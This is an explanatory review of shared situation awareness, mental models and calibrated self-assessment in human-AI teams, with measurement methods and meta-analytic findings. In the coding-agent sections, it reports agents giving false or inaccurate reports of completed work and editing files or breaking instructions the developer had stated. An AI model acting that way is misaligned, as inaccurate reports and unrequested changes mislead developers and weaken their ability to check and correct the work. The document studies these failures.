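# Shared awareness, common mental models and self-assessed uncertainty in human-AI teams

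## What do shared awareness, common models and self-assessed uncertainty mean?

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI system whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal. A doctor who reads scans alongside a diagnostic program can form one, and so can a programmer who gives work to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own. Much of the theory about such teams comes from earlier research on people, especially flight crews and military units. Those researchers hold that teammates need the same understanding of the situation and compatible knowledge of the job and of each other. Work on AI systems has drawn more attention to the need for each teammate to judge accurately how likely it is to be wrong.

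### A programmer and a coding agent

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 logged sessions of developers working with coding agents and extracted 16,118 episodes in which the work broke down and the developer pushed back. Three of those episodes show what happens when one of these needs goes unmet.

A developer's website would not build, so the developer gave an AI agent the error log, which named particular source files and reported an unused variable in one of them. The agent replied that those old files did not exist in the current project and blamed outdated settings at the hosting service. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors from the same files. So the files did exist, and the two partners had different ideas of what the project contained. As a result, they spent time clearing caches and creating placeholder files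 instead of fixing the actual fault.

Another developer asked whether a page of trending memes could have pagination. The agent built infinite scroll and called it pagination, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. The partners differed over what pagination is, so the agent built a feature that the developer apparently had not meant, even though neither was mistaken about the state of the project.

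In the last episode, a developer asked an agent to re-check a piece of work item by item and confirm that it functioned. The agent reported that 10 of 10 tasks were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error because the column for it did not exist. A missing column is an ordinary bug, but the false assurance made this one worse by taking away the developer's reason to look for it.

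Such cases were common among the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied. They had a language model label every episode, with more than one label allowed, and it marked 26.95% as misread intent, 22.58% as inaccurate self-reporting and 11.56% as wrong diagnosis of the project. The figures cover only breakdowns that developers complained about in the chat, so they leave out false reports of success that nobody caught. The largest category does not fit any of the three needs very well. In 38.33% of episodes the agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated outright. The labelling model judged that in most of these the agent had clearly received the instruction but failed to follow it, so a partner can apparently have the right information and still act wrongly.

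### The picture of the moment

The standard account of situation awareness comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who distinguishes three levels: (1) perceiving the things in the environment that matter, (2) comprehending what they mean, and (3) projecting their state in the near future. *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter of a US National Academies report written with military operations in mind, adopts this account.

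For the failing website, level 1 means noticing which files and which variable appear in the log. Level 2 means understanding that such a trivial problem stops the build because the build server treats warnings as errors. Level 3 means foreseeing that clearing the cache will change nothing. Each level depends on the one below it, so the agent's mistaken assumption that the files were gone led to a wrong diagnosis and then a wrong forecast. People often reach one level but not the next. *Rasoi* (2026), a paper on a tool that displays the structural changes an agent makes to a program, describes developers who have perception (level 1) but not comprehension (level 2), because they can see what changed but cannot tell why a dependency moved or why a working behaviour disappeared.

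Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own role requires. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same awareness of the matters their roles have in common. The National Academies chapter illustrates the difference with weather. An air operations officer needs to know how it affects flight patterns, and an army officer needs to know how it affects troop positions and supply vehicles. Neither has to keep track of the other's conclusions, but they need one consistent picture where their goals overlap.

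The website example has the same structure. The developer may need to know when the site must go live, but the agent needs that date only if it affects the work. The agent needs the exact line of every warning. Both need to know which code the server is building. If each has the correct information their role requires, their pictures of this common part will match. But their pictures can also match when both are wrong. After the agent blamed stale settings, the developer went along far enough to pursue workarounds, so for a while they may well have shared the same false picture. Agreement between partners is therefore weak evidence that either is properly informed.

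### Mental models, and what it means to share them

When the developer reads an error log, they draw on what they already know about how build servers behave and what their warnings mean. That knowledge is a mental model, a fairly stable understanding of how something works that a person uses to explain and predict it. The review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) distinguishes a mental model, which sits in long-term memory and which a person can "run" to get predictions, from situation awareness, a passing state that arises when the person applies the model to whatever is in front of them. The developer's picture of the website can change with every build, while their model of how websites get built changes over months.

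A mental model can be useful without being accurate. The psychologist Donald Norman gave the example of people who press the clear key on a calculator many more times than necessary. The habit works every time, even though it isn't based on any real understanding of the machine.

Researchers do not always distinguish mental models from situation awareness. The review criticizes studies that claim to have captured someone's mental model when they measured only what the person knew at that moment. Even the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), an earlier chapter of the same report, counts the perception of current states as part of a mental model. Whether some knowledge belongs to the model or to awareness also depends on how the team divides its work. On a crew with fixed jobs, who does what is stable enough to belong to the model, but when a person and an AI system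 trade tasks as they work, both have to keep track of it as part of the situation. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed that teams convert shared mental models into team situation awareness as they deal with a changing task.

The classic statement of the shared version dates from 1993, when Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse developed it for the study of team training. A shared mental model consists of compatible mental models, across team members, of the task and of one another. The reasoning behind it is about prediction. A member who can foresee what a partner will need and do can act on that without stopping to ask. They proposed that each member carries as many as four models:

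- the task: what there is to do, by what procedures, with what possible outcomes;
- the equipment: the technical systems involved and how they work;
- the team: what the other members are like, including their tendencies and beliefs;
- the team's interaction: who has which role, and who tells whom what, and how often.

Later writers mostly fold these into a task model and a team model. The pagination episode was a mismatch over the task. Tang and colleagues describe another mismatch that concerns the team. A developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the document's format, and the developer then explained that the whole presentation should be in landscape. The agent guessed wrong about the slides, but it also treated a question as an order. Partners have to agree between themselves on whether a question permits changes,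 because knowing more about slides would not settle that.

The word "compatible" is deliberately looser than "identical". *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis, another oversees data collection, an agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. They would gain little from all knowing the same things, but they do need to see how their contributions fit together and where they disagree. Similar mental models can also be wrong in the same way, so researchers who measure them often score accuracy separately from similarity.

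Giving everyone the same documents does not produce a shared model either. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research followed a small team of scientists who kept their notes, specifications and data definitions in one repository that both people and agents could read. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time. One question drew three different answers from three team members, revealing an existing disagreement that sharing the repository had not exposed.

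The term "mental model" applies only loosely to an AI system. Here it refers to whatever representation serves the same function as a person's mental model. Lindley and colleagues use "understands" in a similar way, to refer to the representations that an agent maintains and the actions it produces, without implying humanlike comprehension.

Two related terms come up often. Transactive memory is knowledge divided among members, together with their knowledge of who knows what. The statistician need not learn biology if she knows whom to ask. Common ground is what partners both know or assume, and know that they share. They establish it by asking, confirming and correcting, a process called grounding. Asking the developer what kind of pagination they had in mind would have been grounding.

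### Knowing how likely one is to be wrong

Metacognition means judging one's own knowledge and performance. For an AI system, this means estimating whether its output is right. The quality of these estimates depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the jobs it rates at 70% succeed. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent that succeeds on a third of its jobs and gives every job a one-in-three chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for deciding which jobs to check.

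*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found both qualities poor in coding agents built on three leading models of the time. An agent attempted each of 100 difficult programming tasks, and another agent running on the same model estimated the chance that the finished work was correct. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the true success rate was 35%. The estimates for successes and failures also overlapped almost completely. Newer models have since replaced the three tested, so these figures may be out of date, but developers still complain about false reports of success. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 41% said they often encountered agents that reported work as complete when parts were missing or broken.

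In some settings, people are no better at assessing their own uncertainty. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. In 34 of the 43 rated cases (79%) where participants missed the defect and handed the work over, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for caught ones. Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and those ratings differed more, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. So they had some sense of how thoroughly they had checked, but their confidence barely reflected it.

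Poor self-assessment can start with a poor picture of the situation. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a session in which an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to an online repository and reported "Done". But the code change that the user wanted to update was following a different copy of the project, so the push never reached it. The test results were genuine, but the tests didn't check whether the code had arrived in the right place. A better sense of its own fallibility might have led the agent to check the destination, and so might a better picture of where the code was supposed to go, so the three needs should not be treated as fully independent.

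### The National Academies scheme and the claim behind it

The National Academies chapter on situation awareness combines these ideas into one scheme, in which the person and the AI system each have three models to keep up to date.

The model of the task environment covers current goals, plans, the status of each task and who is currently responsible for it. A person's model of the teammate covers how reliable the AI system is in the situation at hand, while the AI system's model covers the state of its human partner. With a model of the self, a person who notices the effects of fatigue or insufficient training can pass a task on, and an AI system that tracks its own limits can alert a person to step in or attach accurate confidence levels to its output. The committee's report calls this last ability "self-awareness", and a footnote specifies that for an AI system the term means only tracking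 its own performance and capabilities and does not imply any form of consciousness.

The six models must also be aligned. For the task environment, this is the familiar requirement that the person and the AI system share a picture of the situation. The person's model of the AI system should also match the AI system's model of itself. Suppose a programmer relies on an agent for database work, but the agent estimates that it succeeds at such work only half the time. Unless the programmer learns of that estimate, they won't know to check the work for errors such as a missing column. The committee expected mismatches to be common because people and AI systems take in information through different channels and probably interpret it with quite different models.

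All this assumes that an AI system can be a teammate, which not everyone accepts. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that the word "teammate" misleads users about what they are getting, and he preferred terms such as "supertools" that make clear the human is in charge. The committee replied that soldiers already work in teams with dogs. In its view, a teammate needs an interdependent role and some autonomy in carrying it out, which an AI system may have but a helmet or a map does not. A coding agent that plans and executes its own changes meets this functional test more easily than a program that labels scans.

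In its strongest form, the claim is that effective teamwork requires a shared picture of the situation, compatible mental models and sound self-assessment on both sides. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Processes and Effectiveness* (2022) defines effective teamwork as performance beyond that of either partner alone, which researchers call complementarity. The committee judged that a person and an AI system will not achieve this, as is commonly assumed, unless the person can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions based on its input and control it in time, much of which depends on mental models.

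"Requires" is a much stronger word than "benefits from", because it means that a team lacking any one of the three would fall short however good the other two were. The committee was more cautious in places. It wrote that an AI system "may need" a model of its partner and of itself, and it listed as open questions whether either model would improve coordination and how much shared awareness a person and an AI system need.

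## How can shared awareness and shared models be measured?

To learn whether a team needs a shared picture of the situation, researchers try to measure awareness and mental models separately from performance, mostly by asking questions and checking the answers. They can't infer awareness from the team's results, because a team can succeed by luck or fail for reasons unrelated to what its members knew. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. The relationship may be curvilinear. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, found that performance did not change at a steady rate as awareness improved.

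### Questions about the situation

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which researchers use mainly in simulators. They first work out what each role needs to know and write questions that cover all three levels of awareness. The test then runs as follows:

1. The experimenter lets the person work and freezes the simulation at a moment the person cannot predict.
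2. The screens go blank, so the person has to answer from what they have in mind.
3. The experimenter asks questions about the situation as it stood at the freeze.
4. The experimenter scores the answers against the truth, using the simulator's records or the answers of experts with full information, and the simulation resumes.

In the failing website example, an experimenter could freeze the session just after the second failed build, hide the log, and ask the developer which file the error names (level 1), why an unused variable stops the build (level 2), and whether the next build will succeed if the developer clears the cache (level 3). A developer who answers only the first question correctly has seen the log but not understood it.

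The experimenter can also use the same answers to score a team. To measure team situation awareness, the experimenter scores each member on the questions that their own role requires. To measure shared situation awareness, the experimenter compares the members' answers only on the questions that their roles have in common.

Freezing the work is rarely possible outside a simulator. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the screens on. The experimenter signals that a question is waiting, the person accepts it when ready, and the experimenter records the answer and how long it took. A person with good awareness should respond quickly because they either know the answer or know where to look.

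*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM using 243 studies. It compared them mainly on sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as between manual and automated versions of a task. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT and 64% for SPAM. The 94% covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, a separate analysis of each question or level, and enough participants. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, also reports SAGAT's sensitivity across all 152 SAGAT studies as 85.5%, still well above SPAM's.

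SPAM also harmed performance or added to workload in 6 of 15 studies, whereas none of the 11 studies that looked for such an effect from SAGAT found one. Because people can put off a SPAM question until they are less busy, the method may miss the moments when their awareness is worst.

These results favour SAGAT, but Endsley invented the method. Measuring sensitivity also means assuming that the predicted difference existed, so a method that correctly finds no difference counts as having failed. If journals prefer studies that find an effect, published results will make both methods look more sensitive than they are. There is also little evidence on SAGAT's reliability. Moens and colleagues cite one study of nursing students in which its internal consistency, the extent to which its questions measure the same thing, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Moens and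 colleagues still suggest SAGAT as the best current practice, since most of the 38 tools they identified have even less evidence behind them.

Self-ratings are much easier to collect. After the task, people rate how well they followed what was going on, using a questionnaire such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. Most studies that compared its scores with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. Endsley's explanation is that people are really rating their confidence and workload, and that those who happen to do well may also rate their awareness higher afterwards. The programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had caught it, so a self-rating of awareness probably wouldn't have revealed the missed defects either.

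Some researchers hope to measure awareness from bodily signals instead of questions, which would avoid pausing the task. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain's electrical activity in 29 people and its blood oxygenation in 24 while they performed a complex task and monitored automation. In the three electrical-activity studies that Moens and colleagues cover, the signal correlated with scores from direct questions. But bodily signals also change with stress and workload, and eye tracking can show at most that a person looked at something, which covers level 1 but not levels 2 and 3.

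### From ratings to a network

Mental models are harder to measure than awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the source of the six-model scheme, lists the availability of objective measures as a key advantage of shared awareness over shared mental models. An experimenter can test awareness by checking a person's answers against the state of the world, but measuring a mental model also requires finding out how the person connects one thing with another.

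Researchers use several techniques to elicit a mental model (get it into a form that others can examine). On a rating scale, people mark how far they agree with statements about the task. In card sorting, they group cards that name parts of the task, and in concept mapping they arrange actions or ideas in a diagram. In similarity ratings, they judge how closely related concepts are, two at a time. Researchers can also let people describe the task freely and then analyse the content. The other techniques rely on the researcher's own list of concepts, so they cannot reveal ideas the researcher didn't think of.

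Similarity ratings produce a number for every pair of concepts, and a procedure called Pathfinder reduces those numbers to a network. It keeps a direct link between two concepts unless some route through other concepts consists entirely of stronger links. In the invented example below, a developer and a colleague rate each pair of four concepts from the website problem, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related).

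| Pair of concepts | Developer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Code warning and build failure | 7, kept | 3, kept |
| Code warning and server settings | 6, kept | 2, dropped |
| Server settings and build failure | 5, dropped | 5, dropped |
| Cached files and build failure | 3, kept | 7, kept |
| Cached files and server settings | 2, dropped | 6, kept |
| Cached files and code warning | 1, dropped | 1, dropped |

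The developer rated the link between server settings and build failure a 5, the link between settings and warnings a 6, and the link between warnings and the failure a 7. Pathfinder drops the direct link between settings and the failure because both steps of the route through warnings are stronger. It keeps the link between cached files and the failure, although it was rated only 3, because every other route from cached files begins with a weaker step.

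Researchers often compare the networks using an index called C. For each concept, they divide the number of neighbours it has in both networks by the number of distinct neighbours it has in either. Build failure has the same two neighbours in both, so it scores 1. Code warning and cached files each score one half, because one of their two neighbours appears in only one network. Server settings scores 0, because the developer connects it to code warning and the colleague connects it to cached files. C is the average of these scores, here 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

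These two networks share two links, which is not much agreement. Two networks with three links each, drawn at random from the six possible, would share 1.5 on average. Real studies use more concepts, which makes chance agreement easier to rule out.

The example also shows that a plain rating scale can miss differences in reasoning. Both partners rated the relation between server settings and build failure a 5, so a questionnaire with only that item would show perfect agreement. But their networks show that the developer thinks the settings matter because they determine how the server treats warnings, while the colleague thinks they matter because of old cached files. The two would agree to look at the settings and then try to change different things.

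### Does the method change the result?

In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) tested whether this difference matters in practice. They began with 225 candidate studies and kept 23, covering 1,511 human teams. Each study measured how similar the members' mental models were and compared that similarity with team process, team performance or both. Team process means what members do to get the work done, such as coordinating, planning and backing each other up.

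The table gives average correlations, adjusted for measurement error, with the number of study results used for each in brackets. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| How the studies captured structure | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder networks | 0.31 (3) | 0.31 (5) |
| Concept maps or card sorts | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
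| Not at all | 0.05 (9) | 0.32 (9) |

Similarity between team members' mental models predicted performance about equally well however researchers measured it. It predicted team process only when the method captured how members organized their knowledge. The gap was largest for questionnaires and rating scales, where similarity had a correlation of 0.39 with performance and −0.05 with process.

The result for process rests on little data, as the Pathfinder figure comes from only 116 teams. Among the studies that ignored structure, the estimated correlations ranged from roughly −0.3 to 0.4, so similarity may have made a difference in some of them even though the average was near zero. Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against fine comparisons between methods. Even the firmer correlations of about 0.3 are modest, since they mean that similarity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in performance.

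According to the usual theory, compatible models help members anticipate each other, which improves coordination and, in turn, results. A questionnaire that predicts results but not coordination doesn't fit this theory very well. Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus infer that what members know is related to performance, while how they organize that knowledge is related to both performance and process.

Another possibility is that some questionnaires measure accuracy as well as similarity. Members who all know the correct procedure will give the same answers, and their team may do well because they know it, even if agreement adds nothing. The meta-analysis can't separate these explanations because it left out studies that only compared members' models with an expert's.

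### Agreement is not accuracy

Two partners who give identical answers to ten questions about a project agree perfectly, even if five of those answers are wrong. The developer who went along with the agent's mistaken theory about stale settings may have been in a similar position.

Now suppose two other partners each get eight questions right, but one misses the first two and the other misses the next two. They agree only on the six questions that both get right. The first pair therefore scores higher than this pair on similarity (100% against 60%) but lower on accuracy (50% against 80%).

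The second pair also has an advantage that neither score captures, because at least one partner has the right answer to every question. Nancy Cooke, a researcher on team cognition, and her colleagues proposed measuring this as knowledge distribution, the degree to which at least one member knows each important piece of information. The second pair can compare answers to find the four questions they disagree on, and if they can work out whom to believe on each, they can get all ten right. The first pair can compare answers and still get only five right. Working out whom to believe depends partly on how well each partner's confidence tracks their accuracy, which has to be measured separately with calibration and discrimination scores.

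Accuracy limits how far partners can disagree. If two people each answer nine of ten questions correctly, they must both be right on at least eight. But partners can agree completely and still be wrong. Researchers who find that teams perform better when their members have more similar mental models should therefore check whether those models were also more accurate.

Whether similarity or accuracy matters more depends on the question. Similarity is enough for a pure convention, such as which side people pass on in a corridor. The meaning of "pagination" is partly a convention, since the developer and the agent could have worked with either meaning if they had both adopted it. Accuracy also matters for questions of fact, such as whether a source file exists, because teammates can agree and still be wrong. Some researchers nevertheless define shared mental models by agreement alone and treat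 accuracy as a separate matter.

Neither score suits a team of specialists well. As *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* explains, Cooke and colleagues also proposed testing members only on their own roles, or testing them on everyone else's. In a scientific team, the first test would show whether the statistician knows statistics, and the second whether she knows enough about the data collection to notice problems with it.

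Researchers can also ask members how well they think they understand one another. This perceived mutual understanding has correlated with performance in human teams, but it measures how much members believe their mental models overlap, which may differ from how much they actually do. For example, a developer who asked an AI for pagination might rate their mutual understanding highly until they see that it built infinite scroll.

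### When one partner is an AI system

According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, no study as of 2022 had taken measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team. This was partly because, as the review noted, an AI system could not easily complete a rating survey or take part in an interview.

Language models have removed that obstacle. An experimenter can now ask a coding agent to rate the same pairs of concepts as the developer and compare the two networks. In some ways the agent is easier to test than a person. Questions can change a person's mental model by drawing attention to things they had not considered, and people get tired of answering. With an agent, the experimenter can copy the session and put hundreds of questions to the copy without affecting the original.

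SAGAT does not carry over exactly to agents, though. The error log normally stays in the text the agent works from, so blanking the developer's screen does not hide the log from the agent. A question about the log then tests whether the agent can find and use the right line, which is closer to SPAM. To make the conditions comparable, the experimenter would have to remove the log from that text and block the agent's access to the files.

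It is harder to tell whether the answers reflect what drives the agent's behaviour. An agent might correctly answer that a user's question does not authorize any changes, and then edit the file anyway. Tang and colleagues found many episodes in which an agent had clearly received an instruction but still broke it. Many of those agents could presumably have repeated the instruction correctly if asked. People's introspection isn't fully reliable either, but an agent's fluent account of its own reasoning can make it easy to overlook that the account may not match what drives its behaviour. An experimenter can at least vary the wording of a question and check whether the answer stays the same.

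#### Predicting the partner's next move

A prediction test compares what one partner expects the other to do with what the other does. For example, when the user asks the agent why slide 2 is in landscape, the experimenter pauses the session and asks the user whether the agent will explain the layout or change it. The agent then acts, and the experimenter scores the prediction. The experimenter can also ask the agent to predict whether the user will accept a change, reject it or ask about it.

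According to the review, most researchers in the field think mental models are best measured by the expectations they produce, because in theory those expectations are what improve coordination. This method can also be used in the same way for people and AI systems, since it doesn't depend on how either stores knowledge.

A raw prediction score can mislead, however. If an agent edits the file nine times out of ten, a user who always predicts an edit will be right 90% of the time without knowing when the agent will only answer. The experimenter should compare the user's score with the score from always guessing the most common action, or choose cases in which the agent's behaviour varies. A correct prediction can also come from habit or superstition, as with Norman's calculator users. A prediction test shows whether the user's model is useful for the cases tested, and asking users for their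 reasons can help show whether it will work in new ones.

When designers build a fixed rule into an AI system, such as a set order for taking turns, only the person can adapt, and there is one correct expectation to learn. The review argues that measuring the accuracy of the person's expectation then matters more than measuring its similarity to the system's. Many language-model agents behave differently from one run to the next, so the correct expectation is often a probability. An experimenter could run 20 copies of the session and compare the user's estimate of how likely the agent is to make an edit with how often it made one.

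#### Working backwards from behaviour

When nobody can stop the work to ask the partners for answers or predictions, an observer can try to infer their mental models from what they do, using Bayes' rule to update the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an agent took a message as a question or as an order. An agent that took it as a question would start editing the file 10% of the time, and one that took it as an order would do so 60% of the time. If the agent starts editing, the probability that it took the message as an order rises from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If the observer is also 95% sure, from separate evidence, that the user meant a question, the probability that the agent and the user understood the message differently is about 82%. The agent's later actions would raise or lower that figure.

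Seo, Kennedy-Metz and colleagues (2021) took a Bayesian approach to human teams in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*. In two simulated scenarios based on teamwork in cardiac surgery, it detected more than 75% of the cases in which team members' models were misaligned. This is promising for settings where work can't be paused for a SAGAT freeze. But the figure doesn't account for false alarms, which could keep interrupting a surgical team.

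Inferring mental models from behaviour is also accurate only if the assumed link between models and actions is correct. Someone has to specify in advance which mental models a person might hold and how a person with each would act. Stress, fatigue and workload also affect behaviour. When a coding agent breaks an instruction, an observer might wrongly conclude that the agent misunderstood it. Inference from behaviour is probably best for spotting possible mismatches, which direct questions can then confirm or rule out.

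#### Different things under one name

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* concluded that inconsistent terms and a lack of effective measures were limiting progress in the field. Several studies it covers illustrate the measurement problem. Gervits and colleagues (2020) reported a benefit from shared mental models in a human-robot task, but the models were shared among the robots, and the study never elicited the person's model. Hanna and Richards (2018) asked people to rate how much understanding they shared with the virtual characters they worked with. In an older experiment on human teams, Bolstad and Endsley treated having shared displays as equivalent to having a shared task model and did not measure the model itself.

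These may all be worth studying, but they can't test the same claim. If a team does better with a shared display, it may be because the display made the members' models more alike or because it saved everyone time. Only measuring the models before and after the team uses the display could begin to distinguish these explanations.

*[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a research workshop proposal, notes that researchers still elicit people's models of AI systems through interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests, drawings and card sorts. These methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

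Mistaken beliefs about an AI system can do more harm when the system acts on a person's behalf. A developer may believe that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list that tells version-control software which files to leave out. If the belief is wrong, the developer may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company. Asking the developer whether the agent could open a particular file on that list would reveal the belief, but a drawing of how the agent works might not.

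## Do shared models make teams of people work better?

Research on shared mental models grew out of Cannon-Bowers and Salas's observation, around 1990, that highly skilled military teams could often coordinate with hardly any talk. As DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus recount in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), the proposed explanation was that the members had come to understand their work in compatible ways.

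During an operation, a nurse who knows the steps of the procedure and the surgeon's habits can see that the surgeon is about to need a clamp and hold one out before the surgeon asks. The surgeon expects this and reaches for the clamp without looking up. Researchers call this implicit coordination. It fails if the surgeon was planning to do something else first, because then the nurse offers the wrong instrument and the two have to talk.

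If this account is right, teams with compatible models should perform better and need to talk less. Researchers have often tested the first prediction, but DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus noted that the vast majority of studies looked at explicit teamwork rather than implicit coordination, in which teammates work together without talking. Hoeft (2006), in *Investigating the Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination in Teams*, studied this in 60 two-person teams. The best predictor of whether implicit coordination started was the quality of the individual's own mental model, not how closely that model matched the partner's. This makes some sense, since a nurse who knows the operation well can have the right clamp ready whatever the surgeon thinks about the nurse.

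### Pairs in a flight simulator

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) tested the link between shared mental models and performance in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*. They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly a series of combat missions on a PC flight simulator. Each student separately rated the similarity of concepts about the task and the team.

The researchers measured how similar two partners' models were by correlating their ratings. *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, a methods paper, identifies this technique as the quadratic assignment procedure, which also shuffles the concept labels many times to see how high a correlation chance would produce. The similarity score depends on the formula. In the website example, the correlation between the developer's and the colleague's invented ratings is −0.14, although the network index C gave 0.5.

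Pairs with more similar models of either the task or the team later worked together better and performed better. Similarity no longer predicted performance once the analysis accounted for how well the pairs had worked together, which fits the theory that similar models help by improving coordination. But with only 56 pairs, the study could easily have missed a small direct effect of similarity on performance.

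The researchers also measured how similar each pair's models were instead of varying it experimentally, so the pairs with more similar models may have flown better because their models were more accurate.

Later studies supported the result for task models more than for team models. *Scaling the quality of teammates' mental models* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2005) reports a study of 70 undergraduate teams that flew missions on a flight simulator. Teams with more similar task models again performed better, partly through better teamwork, but the similarity of team models had no significant linear relationship with teamwork or performance. Teams that shared a good team model did, however, outperform teams with poorer models or less agreement. Mathieu and colleagues found a similar pattern among 422 air traffic controllers in 43 Navy teams, where shared task models predicted effectiveness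 and shared team models on their own did not.

For a long time there was little evidence. The two simulator studies were the only published ones Lim and Klein (2006) knew of that had analysed more than one of a team's mental models. They also found that few researchers had examined whether the models' accuracy mattered.

### The pooled evidence

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies of 3,738 teams. This analysis was broader than their 23-study analysis of measurement methods because it covered team cognition as a whole, which includes both shared mental models and transactive memory. After adjusting for measurement error, they found that team cognition had a correlation of 0.43 with team process and 0.38 with performance. If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.38 means that about 62% of teams with above-average team cognition would also perform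 above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The correlation was higher when someone judged the team's performance (0.44) than when researchers used an objective measure such as targets destroyed (0.31). A supervisor may rate a team higher just because it works in sync. But objective results also depend on conditions the team can't control, which would weaken the second correlation.

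DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also checked whether team cognition predicts performance beyond what other features of a team predict. Team process and cohesion (the members' attachment to the team) together explained 11.6% of the variation in performance. Adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%.

Later reviews have barely changed the overall figure. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues updated the analysis in 2017 under the same main title, *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*. Across 128 studies, they found correlations of 0.38 with process and 0.35 with performance. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, also found a correlation of 0.35 with performance, across 107 studies. The three analyses share authors and many studies, so their agreement is largely not independent confirmation.

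The 2021 analysis asked when the relationship is stronger. Niler and colleagues expected team cognition to matter most in teams that have little else to hold them together. Some results agreed:

| Kind of team | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| No clear leader / clear leader | 0.35 / 0.28 |
| Relies heavily on outsiders / works fairly independently | 0.41 / 0.32 |
| Mixed in gender, age and the like / similar | 0.42 / 0.32 |

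They also expected a stronger correlation in teams whose members work apart, but found a weaker one. The correlation was 0.36 when members worked at the same time and 0.22 when they mostly worked at different times. It was 0.35 for teams in one place, 0.27 for teams spread across locations, and 0.23 for teams in one place that communicated through technology.

Niler and colleagues suggest that technology might explain this. Members can see what the others have done in chat logs, shared documents and patient records, so they have less need to remember it. Or the work may differ, since surgical and military teams often have to be in the same place and may depend more on anticipating one another.

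After controlling for how the studies defined and measured team cognition, they found that leadership and social mix explained no further variation, and that reliance on outsiders fell just short of statistical significance. Working apart still made a difference. This is therefore their most robust finding, although it contradicted their prediction and rests on few studies (only three of fully scattered teams).

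### Knowledge in common or knowledge divided?

In the 2010 analysis, divided knowledge (transactive memory) looked more useful than knowledge held in common. The 2017 update reversed the order for performance:

| Type of knowledge and outcome | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Held in common, with process | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Divided, with process | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Held in common, with performance | 0.32 | 0.39 |
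| Divided, with performance | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The figures for shared knowledge combine studies that compared team members with each other and studies that compared them with an expert. In the 2010 data, similarity between members correlated with performance at 0.30 and accuracy at 0.34, so similarity showed no advantage over accuracy.

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialized and scattered, and so may depend more on a common understanding of the problem. They cite a study of combat teams in which agreement on goals mattered more than specialized expertise.

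The size of the change is a reason for caution. If the older studies went into the update unchanged, the average raw correlation with performance must have fallen from 0.37 in the older studies to just under 0.2 in the newly added ones for transactive memory, and risen from 0.28 to nearly 0.4 for knowledge held in common. Teams would have had to change a great deal in about a decade to produce those differences. It seems at least as likely that the newer studies used different measures or samples, and according to both meta-analyses, researchers tend to study the two types of knowledge in different ways.

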